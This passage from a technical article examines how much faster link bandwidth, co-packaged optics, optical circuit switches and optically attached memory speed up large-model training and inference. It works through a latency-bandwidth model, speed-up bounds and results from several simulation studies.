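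The new VCSEL links are due to reach the market in 2027 and 2028, and InP wafers could be plentiful again by 2029, so GaAs would have a year or two to benefit from the shortage. Meanwhile, some GaAs capacity is moving to InP. Lumentum is converting its North Carolina plant, which made GaAs chips under its previous owner, Qorvo.

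## How much faster AI models run with more link bandwidth

Companies are ordering lasers faster than factories can make them because they expect faster links to speed up AI computers. The gain depends on how long the processors now wait for data and whether they are waiting for a lot of data or one small message. Published estimates for optical links range from a slight slowdown to an eightfold speedup.

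### What the processors wait for

GPUs that split a matrix multiplication have to wait while they add up their partial results, an operation called an all-reduce. In training, GPUs also use all-reduces to combine the corrections to the model that each computed from its share of the text.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models also exchange tokens between GPUs. Each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs send every token to its chosen experts and send the results back.

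A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill) and then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill produces a set of numbers for every token, the KV cache, which the model stores and reads again at each later step. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (Ding, Nishant and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache for Llama 70B at about 328 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes 3.3 gigabytes. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate GPUs and have to move the cache between them.

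### Start-up delay and transfer time

A simple model covers all of these exchanges:

time = start-up delay + bytes ÷ bandwidth

The start-up delay is the time a message needs to get through the sending chip, the switch and the receiving chip, whatever its size. Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026), in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, measured a round trip of 1.61 microseconds (µs) between two of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, so one way takes about 0.8 µs. A B300 sends up to 0.9 TB/s in each direction. With a link four times as fast, the model gives:

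| Message | Start-up | Transfer at 0.9 TB/s | Total | Total at 3.6 TB/s | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 KB | 0.8 µs | 0.004 µs | 0.804 µs | 0.801 µs | 1.004 |
| 1 MB | 0.8 µs | 1.1 µs | 1.9 µs | 1.1 µs | 1.8 |
| 256 MB | 0.8 µs | 284 µs | 285 µs | 72 µs | 4.0 |

At 720 KB the start-up delay and the transfer take equally long. Below that size, more bandwidth helps less and less.

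Many exchanges take several steps, and each step has its own start-up delay. In one common all-reduce, eight GPUs pass data around a ring in 14 steps. When they sum 8 KB of data, each step carries only 1 KB, so the start-up delays total 11 µs and the transfers take less than 0.02 µs in total.

The model leaves out congestion, flow control and error correction. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* that it underestimated the time for a 256 MB all-reduce on eight H200 GPUs by 38.6%. The model is more useful for explaining which exchanges gain from more bandwidth than for predicting how long they take.

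### The most that faster links can give

Faster links shorten only the time spent on communication. If communication takes a share f of the running time and the links become s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

With f at 32%, doubling the speed of the links makes the whole computer 1.19 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes the computer 1.32 times as fast. Infinitely fast links would make it 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47, times as fast. The formula assumes that the GPUs can't calculate while they communicate. If they can, the gain is smaller.

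The measured share of training time spent on communication varies a lot. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports that communication reached 20% to 55% of each iteration in five production training jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Infinitely fast links could make these jobs run at most 1.25 to 2.2 times as fast. Yoon, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects*, trained an MoE model on eight H100 GPUs and found that exchanging tokens took 44% of the time on average.

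The share of training time spent on communication usually grows with the number of GPUs. In a small test described in *The Life of a Token* (2026), the all-reduce took about 15% of each training step with two GPUs and 24% with seven. *ChipLight* (2026) found in simulations that when a fixed job is spread over more devices, each one has less arithmetic to do but about as much data to send. Large clusters therefore have more to gain from extra link bandwidth.

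### Results from real clusters

*TRANSIT* (2026) compares the same training jobs at 100 and 400 gigabits per second per network card. The faster links raised throughput 1.5-fold on 24 GPUs that divided the model's parameters among them, and 2.4-fold on 16 GPUs that also split individual matrix multiplications.

*TRANSIT* describes software that reduces the need for bandwidth by moving the job onto fewer GPUs and keeping some of the data in the servers' ordinary memory. On eight GPUs, the same fourfold increase in bandwidth gave only 1.3- and 1.5-fold gains. At 100 gigabits per second, each of the eight GPUs did 44% more arithmetic per second than each GPU had when the job used 16.

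Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, recorded the messages in real jobs on up to 4,096 GPUs and calculated how long each job would take on other scale-out networks. Their calculated times differed from measured ones by about 9% on average. Three jobs responded very differently to bandwidth:

- Training Llama 70B on 128 GPUs took about half as long at 200 gigabits per second as at 100. The gains flattened above 800, and going from 800 to 1,600 nearly doubled the cost of the network for a small further improvement.
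- Training Grok-1, an MoE model with 314 billion parameters, on 4,096 GPUs hardly responded, because arithmetic took most of the time.
- Running Llama 8B on eight GPUs hardly responded either.

The calculation kept the GPUs and the scale-up network unchanged. A faster GPU would finish its arithmetic sooner and spend a larger share of its time waiting for data, so the useful bandwidth should rise with each GPU generation.

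Grok's result does not hold for every MoE model. In traces of a smaller DeepSeek MoE model in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), communication dominated the training step in both layouts examined. The layout with smaller groups of experts sent much more traffic and ran more slowly, so how the software divides a model can matter as much as the model itself.

### Faster links in an otherwise unchanged system

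The most direct test of co-packaged optics (CPO) is a simulation by Zhu and colleagues of 1,024 Blackwell GPUs running inference on million-token prompts. The baseline used passive copper for links up to 2 metres, active electrical cables up to 5 metres and optical fibre beyond that. Each baseline GPU had 18 links of 400 gigabits per second, or 7.2 terabits per second each way. The fastest CPO design gave each GPU 128 links of 800 gigabits per second, about 14 times the baseline bandwidth.

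The simulator splits each exchange into packets, follows them through the switches, and models flow control and error correction. Its average error was 17.8% for a server with eight H200 GPUs, 10.3% for the Chinese C500 processor and 1.76% for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack.

With 14 times the bandwidth, the time to the first token fell by only 0.42% to 7.58% across three models. For GLM-5.2, the prefill exchanges became 3.55 to 24.8 times as fast, but arithmetic takes most of the prefill time. The time for each later token fell by 2.93% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 9.36% for GLM-5.2, but rose by 2.50% for Qwen3-235B. Qwen sends its experts messages of just 512 bytes, which gain nothing from more bandwidth, and each conversion between electricity and light adds 10 nanoseconds.

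Communication took 32.4% of GLM-5.2's decode time, so infinitely fast links could have made decoding 1.48 times as fast. The CPO design made it 1.10 times as fast. Much of that gain came from having more links rather than faster ones, because 64 or more links per GPU allow a network layout with less congestion when GPUs exchange tokens.

When Zhu and colleagues added 10% noise to the communication times, the results moved by up to 5.3%. The changes for DeepSeek and Qwen were smaller than that, so they may not be real. The results also depend on links with few errors. With one bit in a thousand wrong before correction, GLM-5.2's throughput rose by only 3.98%, and Qwen's fell by 12.30%.

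The fastest design is unrealistic. At Kohli and Teissier's figure of 8 pJ/bit, its links would draw about 1,600 watts per GPU when fully busy, more than the 1,000 watts a whole B200 draws. They would also carry 12.8 TB/s each way, more than the 8 TB/s the GPU's own memory delivers.

### Larger groups of GPUs

Optics gain much more when they let engineers enlarge the scale-up group. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* compares B300 GPUs in groups of 72 with an imagined optical version that has four times the bandwidth and groups of up to 1,152. The model is a variant of DeepSeek-R1, and each row is one large batch of prompts:

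| Prompt length | GPUs | Arithmetic | Communication, groups of 72 | Communication, optical | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 72 | 16.8 s | 40.6 s | 10.2 s | 2.2 |
| 128,000 tokens | 288 | 14.3 s | 35.5 s | 2.3 s | 2.9 |
| 1 million tokens | 1,152 | 26.2 s | 39.2 s | 1.6 s | 2.3 |

In the first row, all 72 GPUs fit in one group either way, so four times the bandwidth cuts communication time to a quarter. In the other rows, communication time falls 15- and 25-fold because the traffic between racks moves from the slow scale-out network to the fast scale-up one. On 16 GPUs, processing the same million-token prompts is only about 1% faster, because arithmetic takes nearly all the time. The study's largest speedup, more than eightfold, is for a speculative future GPU with much faster arithmetic.

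These results are best cases for optics, since the study assumes that optical links deliver their full speed with no extra delay. Three of its four authors also worked on Lightmatter's study of MoE training. In a test of a more ordinary service, with 72 GPUs and smaller batches, the first token came 12 to 20% sooner for the slowest 1% of requests, but throughput rose by only 1 to 4%. The GPUs that generate the answers were already fully busy, so the total time for the slowest requests barely changed.

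In Lightmatter's own training study, Bernadskiy and colleagues modelled the effects of bandwidth and group size separately for a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 trillion parameters on 32,768 GPUs. With GPUs in groups of 512, training took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long at 14.4 terabits per second per GPU as at 32. When they limited the slower system to groups of 144, as copper would, training with 32 experts took 1.6 times as long as on the faster system, and training with 256 experts took 2.7 times as long. With 256 experts, the smaller groups therefore lengthened training by a factor of about 2, and the lower bandwidth by a factor of 1.3.

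### Delays that optics remove, and one they add

Optics can also reduce the start-up delay. An optical circuit switch passes light from one fibre to another without converting it to an electrical signal. This takes about 10 nanoseconds, compared with about 300 for an ordinary switch. The optical switch takes too long to change its paths for each token. Thürmer and colleagues, most of whom work at the optical-switch company Salience Labs, point out that it doesn't need to, because the same groups of GPUs communicate at every step. The operator can set the paths once, when installing the model.

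In a simulation of 512 processors serving one user with models built for contexts of 5 million tokens, optical switches raised one model's speed from 458 to 698 tokens per second and another's from 775 to 1,277, a 65% gain for the second. Most messages were between 4 and 64 KB. Quadrupling the bandwidth of every port barely changed the second model's gain, which went from 64.8% to 62.8%. With 16 users at once, the optical switches cut the first model's step time by only 7%, compared with 34% for a single user, because reading the stored context from memory took up more of the time.

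Optical links can also add delay, particularly when their microrings sit under a GPU. Yoon, Chen and Yu simulated systems with 16 GPUs on each wafer, connected by optical waveguides. The rings warmed and cooled by 10 to 11 degrees as the GPUs switched between calculating and waiting. A published tuning circuit could not follow such quick changes, so the links stopped until it caught up. This made training iterations 16% longer for one MoE model and 25% longer for another. A tuning circuit eight times as fast would remove the stall.

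Yoon and colleagues also found that raising the bandwidth of an ideal electrical network from 1.5 to 2.3 TB/s per GPU changed the iteration time by less than 0.3%. Changing the layout of the links had a much larger effect. Giving each GPU its own optical port, instead of having them share one link between each pair of wafers, made training 2.3 times as fast for the model whose groups of experts spanned two wafers.

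### Memory reached by light

Optical links could also give processors more memory. Ding and colleagues at the chip company Marvell designed a box with 32 terabytes of memory for up to 16 servers. A fixed arrangement of fibres connects every server to each of the 16 memory modules, so the box needs no switch. An emulated read took 283 nanoseconds on an idle system and about 350 on average, compared with 800 to 900 for a pool with an electrical switch. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) describes a closely related design from the start-up Celestial AI.

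The main use is to store KV caches so that GPUs don't have to recompute them. In measurements by Ding and colleagues, eight H200 GPUs reloaded the cache of a 405-billion-parameter model from the server's own memory up to 100 times as fast as they could recompute it. Reloading from solid-state disks was at most 9.7 times as fast as recomputing, and for small models it was sometimes slower.

In a simulation with 300 simultaneous conversations, a server with 2 terabytes of memory had to discard most of its caches. With the optical memory, it kept them all, and the average time to first token fell by a factor of 6.6, to 2.7 seconds. The simulation gave one server all 32 terabytes of the optical memory. If 16 servers shared it equally, each would get 2 terabytes, and the gain would be smaller unless they could reuse one another's caches.

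Remote memory is much less useful for data that the GPUs need at every step. Each server can read Marvell's memory at 128 gigabytes per second, a limit set by its PCIe slot. The 405-billion-parameter model's cache for 100,000 tokens is 48 gigabytes, so loading it would take about 0.4 seconds. That delay is acceptable once per request, but decoding would slow to fewer than three tokens per second if the GPUs had to reload the cache for every token. Eight H200 GPUs can read the cache from their own HBM in just over a millisecond.

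Some models avoid this problem by reading only part of their context. GLM-5.2 reads about 0.5% of the stored context per step in most of its layers. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, a shared pool of fast flash memory on the scale-up network raised its speed and throughput by a factor of 1.31. Models that read their full context gained little. Added delay hurt performance much less than reduced bandwidth did, so the memory can sit some distance from the processor if the link has enough bandwidth.

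Replacing HBM altogether would take much more link bandwidth. A Rubin GPU reads its memory at 19.2 TB/s, more than ten times what NVLink carries in one direction. Moving that much data by light would take about 1.2 kilowatts at 8 pJ/bit, in addition to the power the memory chips use. At the 0.75 pJ/bit that Kohli and Teissier estimate for slow GaAs laser links, it would take about 115 watts. GaAs links could then also connect GPUs to memory outside the package, but nobody has yet measured a complete link at that efficiency.
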